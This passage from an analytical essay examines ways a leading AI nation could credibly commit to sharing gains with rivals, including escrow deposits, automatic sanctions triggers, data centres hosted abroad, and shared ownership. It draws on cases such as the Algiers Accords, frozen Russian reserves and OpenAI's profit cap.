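A rival might still close its last laboratory if the leader had enough to lose by cheating afterwards. The leader could put valuable assets in escrow, the earlier example of a reducible cost. Neither side would have to rely on the other's good faith, but both would have to trust the third party that holds the assets.

### How two enemies used escrow in 1981

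In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets. By January 1981 each side held something the other wanted, and neither would go first. Algeria mediated, and the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), better known as the Algiers Accords, set out an exchange in four steps:

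1. The United States moved $7.955 billion of Iranian cash, gold and securities into an escrow account in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Once Algeria's central bank confirmed that the assets had arrived, Iran had to let the 52 American hostages leave.
3. The Algerian government certified that they had left safely.
4. Algeria's central bank then released the assets. Of the total, $3.667 billion paid off bank loans, $1.418 billion stayed behind to cover disputed debts, and about $2.87 billion went to Iran.

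Until step three, either side could cancel on 72 hours' notice, and the assets would return to the United States. If the United States cancelled but the hostages got out within the 72 hours, Iran would still get its money.

The exchange worked. It was over quickly and depended on a fact that was easy to check, whether 52 people had left Iran. An AI deal could use escrow in the same way for each round of a gradual exchange, with inspectors certifying that a laboratory has closed.

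But the Accords also contained a promise much more like the one an AI leader would make. The United States pledged never to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, "politically or militarily". Iran could take complaints to arbitration, but the United States had deposited nothing that it would lose by breaking the pledge. In 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. It could argue that this did not break the pledge, because a nuclear programme is not a purely internal affair.

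### A deposit against later conduct

To back a promise that lasts for decades, the leader and the rival would have to settle more than Iran and the United States did.

| What they have to settle | A possible answer | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the leader deposits | Gold and other countries' bonds | The assets lose their value |
| Who holds the deposit | The central bank of a neutral country | The leader threatens that country |
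| What counts as a breach | A missed payment, or an attack on the rival | The leader attacks secretly |
| Who decides | A panel with one member from each side and a neutral chair | The panel is too frightened to rule against the leader |
| Who gets a forfeited deposit | The rival, or poor countries | The rival invents a breach to collect the money |
| When the leader gets it back | After a fixed number of years | The leader waits, then breaks its promise |

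The leader's own currency would make a poor deposit, because the leader could create more of it. The rival would be less tempted to invent breaches if it received only the payments the leader had failed to make, and the rest of the deposit went to countries outside the dispute.

### When the leader gets its money back

Patell and Guest point out that a leader could keep its promise until it had recovered the deposit, then break the promise the next day. Never returning the deposit doesn't solve this, because a leader that will never get its money back loses nothing by forfeiting it.

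Suppose the leader values money received a year from now at 90% of money received today. Losing a deposit of 100 that is due back in ten years would then be equivalent to losing about 35 today. This penalty rises to 90 when the deposit is one year from being returned, and disappears once the leader has the money. If the holder instead keeps the 100 permanently and pays the leader 5 a year in interest, starting next year, the leader would lose income worth 45 by cheating. A permanent deposit can therefore deter a breach, but in this example it has to be more than twice as large as the penalty the rival wants.

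Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the leader can keep using, such as AI chips in a foreign data centre. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit several years after the leader's AI reached an agreed level of ability. The rival would have those years to catch up or negotiate a new balance of power. But the leader would have a reason to announce as early as possible that its AI had reached that level, so that the waiting period would begin. The delay would also do little to help a rival that was falling further behind.

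### A deposit that shrinks as the leader grows

Nobody knows how large the deposit should be. In the earlier game it had to equal the leader's whole gain from domination, which no one can measure in advance. Even a much smaller deposit would be politically difficult. For a country with an output of $30 trillion a year, a deposit of 5% of annual output would be $1.5 trillion.

A fixed deposit also runs into the power-shift problem. If output grew tenfold, the $1.5 trillion deposit would fall from 5% of output to 0.5%, and the leader would have to add $13.5 trillion to restore the original share.

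Patell and Guest mention increasing the deposit as the economy grows, but this only works if the leader keeps paying. If the leader waited until output had grown tenfold, it would owe another $13.5 trillion but would risk only the $1.5 trillion already deposited if it refused. More frequent top-ups would keep the deposit closer to its intended size, but AI abilities might jump suddenly between top-ups.

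The Algiers Accords included a fund, held by a Dutch bank, to pay claims against Iran that a tribunal in The Hague approved. The fund began with $1 billion of Iranian money, and Iran had to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Iran did so for years, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000). But in November 1992, several large awards reduced the balance to about $254 million, and Iran stopped refilling it.

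Iran argued that the remaining money was enough, because the private claims still pending totaled at most $62 million before interest. The tribunal replied that the two governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank over time, but had not. It found Iran in breach but didn't order it to pay, because it expected Iran to comply. Iran paid nothing, and in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the judges formally asked it to refill the fund, while acknowledging that they could not enforce their decisions.

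The fund still largely served its purpose. The U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal* puts the awards to American citizens and companies at more than $2.5 billion, and Iran said in the 2004 case that it had paid all awards against it. The money already in the account was good security, but Iran stopped meeting its duty to add more once it decided that more was unnecessary. An AI leader could easily decide the same about a deposit that was supposed to grow tenfold.

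Interest can make a deposit grow without new payments, though probably not as fast as an AI-driven economy. The leader could also deposit things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as the prized historical artefacts Patell and Guest suggest. A country might hate to lose its founding documents, but a government bent on domination would probably accept the loss.

A small deposit could still help with a promise to share money. If the leader always kept the next two years' payments in escrow, the rival would have two years of income after a breach and could use that time to restart its AI programme. That wouldn't deter a dominant leader, but it would be less dangerous for the rival to stop racing.

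### Taking the deposit back by force

A leader strong enough to dominate its rival may also be strong enough to recover its deposit. As a partial remedy, Patell and Guest suggest that the holder destroy the assets at the first sign of a breach. The leader would then have to attack the rival and the holder at the same time.

Dividing the deposit among several holders would make a surprise attack harder. Suppose five countries each hold part of it, and each destroys its part if any of the others is attacked. If the leader has an 80% chance of surprising any one of them, and the chances are independent, it has about a 33% chance of surprising all five. But the leader may not need surprise, because it could threaten each government with losses far greater than the deposit's value if that government destroyed its part.

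### What Europe can do with Russia's reserves

The Russian central bank's frozen reserves show how a holder behaves when the owner is a great power. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union (EU) froze the reserves Russia kept at Euroclear in Belgium. At the end of September 2026, Euroclear held €204 billion of Russian assets under sanctions, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). That is roughly a tenth of Russia's yearly output.

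The freeze has held for more than four years, and Russia has no access to the money or its earnings. Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) reports that Euroclear has received €3.6 billion in income from the assets so far in 2026.

Confiscating the reserves has proved much harder than freezing them. In December 2025 EU leaders considered using them to fund a loan to Ukraine, but Belgium feared it might have to repay Russia, and the leaders decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. EU foreign ministers reopened the question in a letter in August 2026, while accepting that no member state should bear undue financial risk (Blackburn, 2026, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*). In November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said the push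 to use the assets had made investors doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law (*Investors Doubt EU's Commitment to Rule of Law Over Frozen Russian Assets*, 2026).

Russia's central bank has responded in court. Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) reports that in September the bank challenged a European regulation that stops it from recovering €200 billion. In November it asked a Belgian court to send a bailiff to seize documents from Euroclear. According to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026), the bank's lawyers suspect that officials rewrote the rules over the summer to suit Euroclear.

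It is encouraging for a rival that a medium-sized country can keep a nuclear power's money for years. But losing the use of such a large sum has not made Russia end the war. This is only a partial test of escrow, since Russia never agreed to forfeit the reserves if it invaded and may not have expected to lose them. Its agreement would also have removed much of Belgium's legal worry.

An AI leader would see from this case that lawmakers can change the rules after the money arrives, so it would probably insist on a holder outside any alliance that includes its rivals. But such a country might have no army or allies to protect it if the leader demanded its deposit back. Belgium, by contrast, belongs to NATO, so Russia could not take its reserves back by force without risking a war with the United States.

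### Penalties that trigger themselves

If the holder might hesitate to punish a breach, the parties could make punishment the default. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this with a mechanism called *snapback*. The United Nations lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and any country in the deal could start restoring them by reporting a serious breach. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* explains that sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not block the sanctions' return on their own.

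Britain, France and Germany gave notice under the mechanism on 28 August 2025. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions relief (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). A month after the notice, an arms embargo, a ban on uranium enrichment and other measures were back in force (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*).

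The trigger worked, but it still depended on agreement about which country was entitled to use it. In 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years earlier, tried to restore the sanctions, and UN officials declined to act. Iran cited this precedent in 2025, according to Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025), and refused to recognise the reimposed sanctions.

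Snapback didn't keep Iran within the deal's limits either. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, after the United States had abandoned the deal and restored its own sanctions. The deal had no automatic penalty for the United States, the stronger party, whereas an AI agreement would need to bind the stronger party above all.

Patell and Guest describe a more direct version for AI, in which a mechanism cuts the power to the leader's military data centres if it detects a first strike. A 30-day delay would be far too long for an attack that might be over in hours, but a faster mechanism leaves less time to correct a mistake. Letting someone stop the mechanism would reduce that danger, but a dominant leader could then threaten that person.

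False alarms make the penalty weaker as well as unfair. Let *d* be the chance that the mechanism punishes a real breach, and *f* the chance that it punishes an honest leader at some point during the agreement. An aggressive leader holds back only if

$$m(d - f) \ge V$$

where *m* is the penalty and *V* is the gain from domination. Suppose *V* is 100 and the mechanism catches nine breaches in ten. If the chance of a false alarm is 10%, the penalty has to be 125, and an honest leader can expect to lose 12.5. At 30% the penalty has to be about 167, and an honest leader can expect to lose 50. It would rather fight the war that costs it 20 in the earlier game than sign.

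In this example, the chance of a false alarm over ten years can be at most 15%. A mechanism that checks for an attack every day can therefore misfire on only about one day in 22,500. Requiring two independent detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower the chance of catching a real breach from 90% to 81%.

The rival might also trigger a false alarm to cripple the leader. Patell and Guest think that forging a message may be harder than jamming one, but that setting off physical sensors may be easier than fooling them completely. They suggest locking the assets for a limited time instead of destroying them, which would reduce the harm from mistakes but also the penalty for a deliberate breach.

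A false alarm could endanger the rival too, because once the mechanism has destroyed the leader's deposit, the leader has nothing left in escrow to lose by breaking its promise.

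## Do data centres on foreign soil give their hosts a hold over the leader?

Unlike gold, AI chips can stay in use while another country holds them, so a deposit of chips would never have to be returned. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its chips in a country it has little control over, and still use them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its promise, the host might seize or destroy the chips.

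Placing data centres abroad would cost an honest leader very little. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), uses a financial model to compare the lifetime value of the same data centre in ten countries. Before the 2026 war with Iran, a site in the UAE was worth about 3.5% more than one in the United States.

But operators replace chips every three to six years, and newer chips outclass them well before that. Suppose a leader puts 30% of its computing power abroad and then installs every new chip at home. If its total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the current rate, the foreign share falls to 12% after one year and 5% after two. The agreement would therefore have to cover future chips, but the leader could stop sending them, as Iran stopped refilling its security fund. The missed shipments would at least warn the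 rival, provided someone was counting them.

### What the host can and cannot do

| Part of the data centre | Who controls it | Consequence after a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land and buildings | The host | Its police can occupy the site |
| Electricity | The host, if the site runs on its grid | It can switch the chips off in minutes |
| Network links | Mostly the host | It can cut the leader off from chips that still work |
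| Encryption keys | The leader | The host cannot read the stored models or data |
| Model weights | The leader, which keeps copies at home | The leader loses no model |
| Software updates | The leader's companies | Seized machines become harder to use |
| Spare parts and new chips | The leader's companies and their suppliers | Broken machines stay broken |
| Military protection | Often the leader | The host may be unable to get in |

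A host can thus take computing power away from the leader much more easily than it can use that power itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host does not automatically control the models a foreign company trains on its soil, and that a locally run model soon falls behind without its developer's updates. This hardly matters for deterrence, since the leader loses the same chips whether the host runs them or leaves them idle.

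Control over electricity probably gives the host its strongest hold over the leader. In the UAE, officials can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, and they could presumably also direct them to cut off the power. A leader could protect itself by generating power on site, as many American data centres already do with gas turbines, although it would still need gas delivered to the site.

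The host can also restore the power, so it can match the punishment to the breach. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a one-day cut at a one-gigawatt site would cost the leader about $65 million. This would be a reasonable response to a late payment, and the host could restore the power if the complaint turned out to be false.

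### Where the computing power is now

Very little of the leading computing power is in places where a foreign government could switch it off. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance, and China had 15%. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the European Union has less than 5%. Europe's major reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

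Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

The five largest of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States. The biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.246 gigawatts. The 99 sites total 15.7 gigawatts, so moving 30% of that capacity abroad would shift 4.7 gigawatts, slightly more than the five largest sites combined. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a construction cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips, so the share moved abroad would cost about $180 billion to build. The real figure would be higher, because the 99 sites contain only about 46% of the world's AI computing power.

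The largest project outside the United States that resembles the proposal is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, a planned five-gigawatt site that the two governments announced in May 2025. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a Center for a New American Security report, states that the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, and the first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion.

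By early December 2026, builders had finished two buildings with a combined 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. That is a little over 1% of the capacity Epoch AI tracks. It was also unclear who would use the campus. In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the intended first tenant, had not signed a lease. OpenAI said it was making good progress with the UAE.

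Neither government intended the campus as security for a promise to anyone else. Even if they had, all five gigawatts would be worth only about $150 billion at the first phase's price per gigawatt, a tenth of the $1.5 trillion deposit considered earlier.

### The Iranian strikes

In early March 2026, Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against it. Its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Amazon as reporting structural damage, lost power, and water damage from fighting the fires.

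Amazon divides each of its regions into separate groups of data centres so that one accident cannot stop them all, but in Bahrain a second group failed in April and the whole region went offline. In July, Iran claimed to have hit Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. Amazon announced in September that it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE groups.

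These were general cloud facilities, and most customers had moved their work elsewhere before the losses became permanent. A leader with spare capacity at home could do the same. But if it had 30% of its computing power in one region, it would have much more trouble finding enough capacity elsewhere.

The strikes are a serious problem for the proposal, because a country that was not part of any deal destroyed assets that a host was supposed to protect. An honest leader could lose its deposit this way, just as it could through a false alarm. In the earlier game, the rival could tolerate a 20% chance of failure. A 20% chance that a regional war destroys the data centres first would leave no room for any other cause of failure.

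Iran has also threatened the AI campus. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed site. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Officials now expect to spread most of the project across the country, and are considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured.

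Spreading the data centres out would help protect them from missiles, and the host could still cut the power to each one. Relying on the leader's army for protection could weaken the host's hold. A small country may need American interceptors and soldiers to protect an American data centre from Iran, and those soldiers could also keep the host's own police out. To avoid this, the host would need enough force to defend the site without the leader, and few small countries have that.

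### How long replacement would take

If the host does seize the chips, the leader can buy more. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock of chips grows at that rate too. A leader that starts with a stock of 1 will therefore have bought another 2<sup>*t*/9</sup> − 1 after *t* months. If it loses a fraction *f* of its chips, it is back to its old level once these purchases equal *f*, which takes

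$$t = 9\log_2(1+f)$$

months. For a loss of 30%, that is 3.4 months. The calculation assumes that growth continues, that the leader keeps its usual share of the supply, and that it has somewhere to install the new chips. It also ignores old chips that wear out in the meantime.

The supply assumption matters most. If the leader can get only a share *s* of the new chips it would normally have bought, *f* in the formula becomes *f*/*s*:

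| Share of its chips the leader loses | Normal supply | Half the normal supply | A quarter of the normal supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 30% | 3.4 months | 6.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 50% | 5.3 months | 9 months | 14.3 months |
| 75% | 7.3 months | 11.9 months | 18 months |

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. So a rival should probably care more about who supplies the leader's next chips than about who hosts its current ones. If suppliers cut deliveries to a quarter of the normal rate, recovering from the loss of 10% of its chips would take the leader about as long as recovering from the loss of 40% would with normal deliveries. The suppliers' threat to cut deliveries would weaken as the leader built more chip factories at home.

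A shortage of buildings could also lengthen the delay. American projects take an average of about 24 months from approval to having chips running, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The leader would face no extra delay if it was already building data centres at home for its new chips. But if it had planned to put 30% of the new chips abroad too, and could install only the other 70%, the delay would be about 4.6 months instead of 3.4.

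A government could also shorten the delay by ordering cloud companies to move chips from advertising or online shopping to its AI programme. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so this might make up much of the loss within weeks.

Newer chips also do more work per unit of computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the capacity to run agents were the right measure and its growth held at that pace, the leader would recover from a 30% loss in about two months.

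Better training methods would also help the leader. Egan cites research showing that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. With its remaining 70% of chips and no new ones, the leader could train a model as good as today's after about four months. If chip deliveries also continued as normal, it would need a little under two months.

None of this puts the leader back where it would have been without the seizure. When it has replaced the lost 30%, it has the computing power it started with, but it would otherwise have had 30% more by then. The gap closes slowly, and after a year the leader would still be more than one and a half months behind its original schedule, even if the interruption had not slowed its research.

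### Would a few months matter?

Data centres on foreign soil might give their hosts a hold over the leader if the two sides were close. Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of months could be decisive also implies that losing a few months could be disastrous. A rival three months behind might draw level while the leader rebuilt, but only if it still had a working AI programme, which the sharing deal would have required it to close. It would then have to restart that programme during the leader's delay, and 3.4 months is very little time for that.

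The leader also chooses when to cheat. It can wait until it has finished training the system that makes it dominant, copy the weights home, and run them on the 70% of its chips that foreigners cannot reach. By then the foreign data centres would matter much less to its power, so losing them would be mostly a financial penalty.

Losing the foreign data centres would be too small a financial penalty to make the leader keep its promise. Suppose again that the leader owes the rival $500 billion a year. The foreign sites in the example cost about $180 billion, and even if they cost twice that, the leader would recover its loss within the first year of not paying. Losing the sites would do more harm while the leader was still training its best systems, so this kind of deposit suits promises that fall due before the leader becomes dominant.

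Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more optimistic about the host's influence. They compare a group of hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power would probably be enough to do real damage if the hosts could credibly take it offline. This is plausible for companies with customers to serve. But by the formula above, a government that lost 8% of its chips would replace them in about a month.

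### Whose side would the host take?

Data centres give the host country leverage over the leader, but the host may prefer to use it for its own benefit. A leader that builds abroad is in the position of Vernon's mining company, so the host can raise taxes or demand cheap computing power in return for leaving the chips alone. It may well do both without speaking up for the leader's distant rivals.

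The UAE would be especially unlikely to protect China's interests. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, it depends on American companies for chips, and it hosts American troops. If the United States stopped paying China, the UAE would have to give up a lot to punish the United States, and China could hardly offer enough to make up for that, especially once the United States had become dominant.

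American advice on where to build data centres supports the same conclusion. Egan wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, with less advanced computing power for other partners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend a wider group of democracies, and warn against relying too much on the Gulf because of its wars and its ties to China. Both recommendations make sense for a country that wants to keep control of its computing power, so they would put the chips where a rival could least expect anyone to seize them.

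Spreading chips across several host countries helps only if those countries act. If five countries each held 6% of the leader's chips and each had a 50% chance of seizing them, the leader would lose 15% of its chips on average and replace them in less than two months. A government that saw its neighbours hesitate would also be less willing to confront the leader alone.

The rival itself would be the most reliable host, because it would not need anyone's permission to respond to a breach. It would also be tempted to seize the chips on the first day for its own programme. Remote locks could make stolen chips useless, but a leader would still be reluctant to risk a large share of its computing power. The leader could begin with 1%, but it could replace that in about four days, so the rival would gain almost no hold over it.

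## Does shared ownership of AI companies or facilities bind the leader?

An owner has a claim to part of what the leader earns, and that claim grows with the earnings, whereas a country that hosts the leader's data centres can only threaten to take something away. If a rival owned a fifth of the leading AI company, nobody would have to estimate the gains beforehand, and the leader would not have to keep adding to a deposit.

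Ownership can bring a share of the profits, votes on the company's decisions, and physical control of the machines, but having one of these does not guarantee the others. An airline shareholder receives part of the profits and can vote for directors, but still needs a ticket to board a plane.

### How an owner can lose what it owns

| What the rival has | Dilution | A new law | Nationalisation | Moving the work elsewhere |
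| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A share of profits | The company gives new shares to insiders | A special tax takes the profits | The government decides how much compensation to pay | The profits appear in a company the rival has no share in |
| Votes | New shares carry more votes | Foreigners lose the right to vote | The votes disappear | The rival votes on the affairs of an empty company |
| Physical control | No effect | No effect on machines outside the leader's territory | The leader gets only the machines it can reach | The machines still work, but newer ones outclass them |

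Dilution can reduce an owner's share of the votes without reducing the value of its shares. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and the rival holds 20 of its 100 shares, worth 200. If the company sells another 100 shares at the fair price of 10 each, it is worth 2,000. The rival's shares are still worth 200, but it now has 10% of the votes instead of 20%. If the company instead gives the new shares to its founders for nothing, the rival's share of the votes still falls to 10%, and its shares also lose half their value.

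Company law forbids the crudest of these tricks, and a court could make a founder undo them. A home government is harder to stop because it can change the law.

### A contract to give away windfall profits

A company can promise away part of its profits without issuing any shares. Under the Windfall Clause, mentioned earlier as an easy promise to make early, an AI company agrees by contract to donate part of any enormous future profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest rates that work like income tax brackets:

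| Company's yearly profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this bracket that it gives away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, the company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, nearly a tenth of its profits. They estimate that signing would cost less than $1 billion in today's money for a company with only a 1% chance of earning that much.

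*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English contract law, argues that a company about to earn the profits would usually do better to break the contract. If it keeps its word, it pays $488 billion. If it refuses, and there is an even chance that a court orders full payment, it can expect to pay $244 billion plus legal fees. If the case comes to court before the profits do, a judge may dismiss them as "remote speculation" and award very little. The company could also sell its nearly finished system to a buyer that never signed the clause, and the court would not undo the sale if the buyer acted in good faith.

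English law would treat a rival somewhat better than a charity. Courts will not order a company to keep a promise for which it received nothing, but a rival that closes its AI programme gives something in return. Courts also regard some company shares as unique, so they may order a company to hand over shares it promised, whereas they would award only damages if it failed to pay money it promised.

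The home government could make the clause worthless to foreigners without changing the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause might excuse a company whose donations and taxes together passed some threshold. If it did, the government could raise the company's taxes until the company owed foreigners nothing.

### Selling shares to the world

The law governing ordinary shares is long settled. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes using that law to let investors everywhere, including rival governments, buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. In one version, a single country could hold up to a fifth of the leading company. The home government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell.

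Bostrom expects self-interest to protect foreign investors. If powerful people in the company's home country own the same shares, they will resist any attempt to seize the company. Multinationals do something similar when they take on prominent local families as partners in countries with unreliable courts. Bostrom also thinks property law may be more robust than an institution designed specifically for AGI.

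This argument works better against nationalisation of the whole company than against measures aimed only at foreigners. Suppose Americans own 80% of the company and the rival owns 20%. If the government takes everything, the Americans lose four times as much as the rival. But if it forces the rival to sell to American investors at half price, those investors gain a tenth of the company's value, so they might lobby for the sale. A 2024 American law singled out a foreign owner in much this way. It required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

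A government can also reduce what the shares are worth without taking them. Bostrom notes that the United States can already restrict foreign investors' votes and make companies fill government orders first, in extreme cases at controlled prices. If the government bought most of the leading company's output this way, there might be little profit left for any shareholder.

Foreign shareholders might have little voting power from the start. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares have one vote each, while Class C shares, which could go to founders, have 1,000. If a company issued 990 Class A and 10 Class C shares, the Class C owners would receive 1% of the profits but hold 91% of the votes.

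Bostrom accepts that owning shares would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own AI programmes. The United States could still refuse to sell them its best systems, however much of the company they owned. He hopes only that investment would lead these rivals to race less urgently.

To share benefits through ownership, the leader would have to give rivals shares or sell them below the market price. A rival that buys shares at the market price has already paid for the gains that investors expect, so the leader has shared nothing. The rival has bought a kind of insurance, since the shares will be worth most if the leader wins the race.

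### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI is the fullest test so far of a promise to give up windfall profits. It began as a non-profit in 2015, and in March 2019 it created a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, to raise billions for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cap the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would belong to the non-profit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

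The cap seems to have gone up instead. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would become about 620 times after ten years and more than 3,800 times after twenty.

OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, resisted the plan, while new investors pushed for it. According to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*, half of a $40 billion investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring and the removal of the cap.

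In May 2025 OpenAI announced a compromise in which the non-profit would stay in control but ordinary shares would replace the capped ones. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter (OpenAI, 2025) that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

That explanation should worry a rival. The cap mattered most if one company won enormously, and OpenAI dropped it when that seemed less likely. If such a win becomes likely again, nothing obliges OpenAI to bring the cap back.

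The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether the non-profit lost by this change depends on how much OpenAI earns. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI earned $1.2 trillion, the non-profit would have received $200 billion under the caps and would receive $312 billion now. If OpenAI earned $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the caps but would receive $2.6 trillion now, plus whatever the extra shares were worth. The non-profit therefore loses most if OpenAI's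 earnings are extremely large, which is the case OpenAI designed the caps for.

The attorneys general did more to protect the non-profit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions OpenAI accepted. Only the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, who must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. A Foundation committee can also halt the release of a model. According to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), the Foundation has a special Class N share that would let it control the board even if it sold its 26% stake.

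The Foundation's independence from the company it controls is less clear. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board.

At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it owned. Giving has since increased. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported in early December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million. The Foundation may soon be able to sell its shares more easily, since OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in mid-2026,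 according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026).

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The attorney general used this power to keep an American charity in control of the company, but did not preserve the cap on investors' profits. A foreign rival could expect even less protection if its interests conflicted with America's.

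### What foreign investors got from Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave foreign investors another way to buy into a leading AI developer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale alongside it. Some foreign state funds, including Singapore's GIC and Abu Dhabi's MGX, had invested in earlier rounds.

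The listing mainly made the shares easier to sell. A rival that owned some could sell them once it began to distrust the leader, if it sold before other investors did. Until then, it would have a claim only on the profits left after the company had paid its bills. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put Anthropic's future leases for computing power and infrastructure at $417 billion.

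Foreign shareholders gained very little influence. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special Class F share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to look after the company's public mission.

Owning shares in an AI company does not give someone access to its models either. In June, the US government told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including any who owned part of the company.

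A large stake would also be very expensive. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, so a fifth of it would have cost about $300 billion. The American government would almost certainly have stopped China from buying that much.

### Intelsat and American dominance

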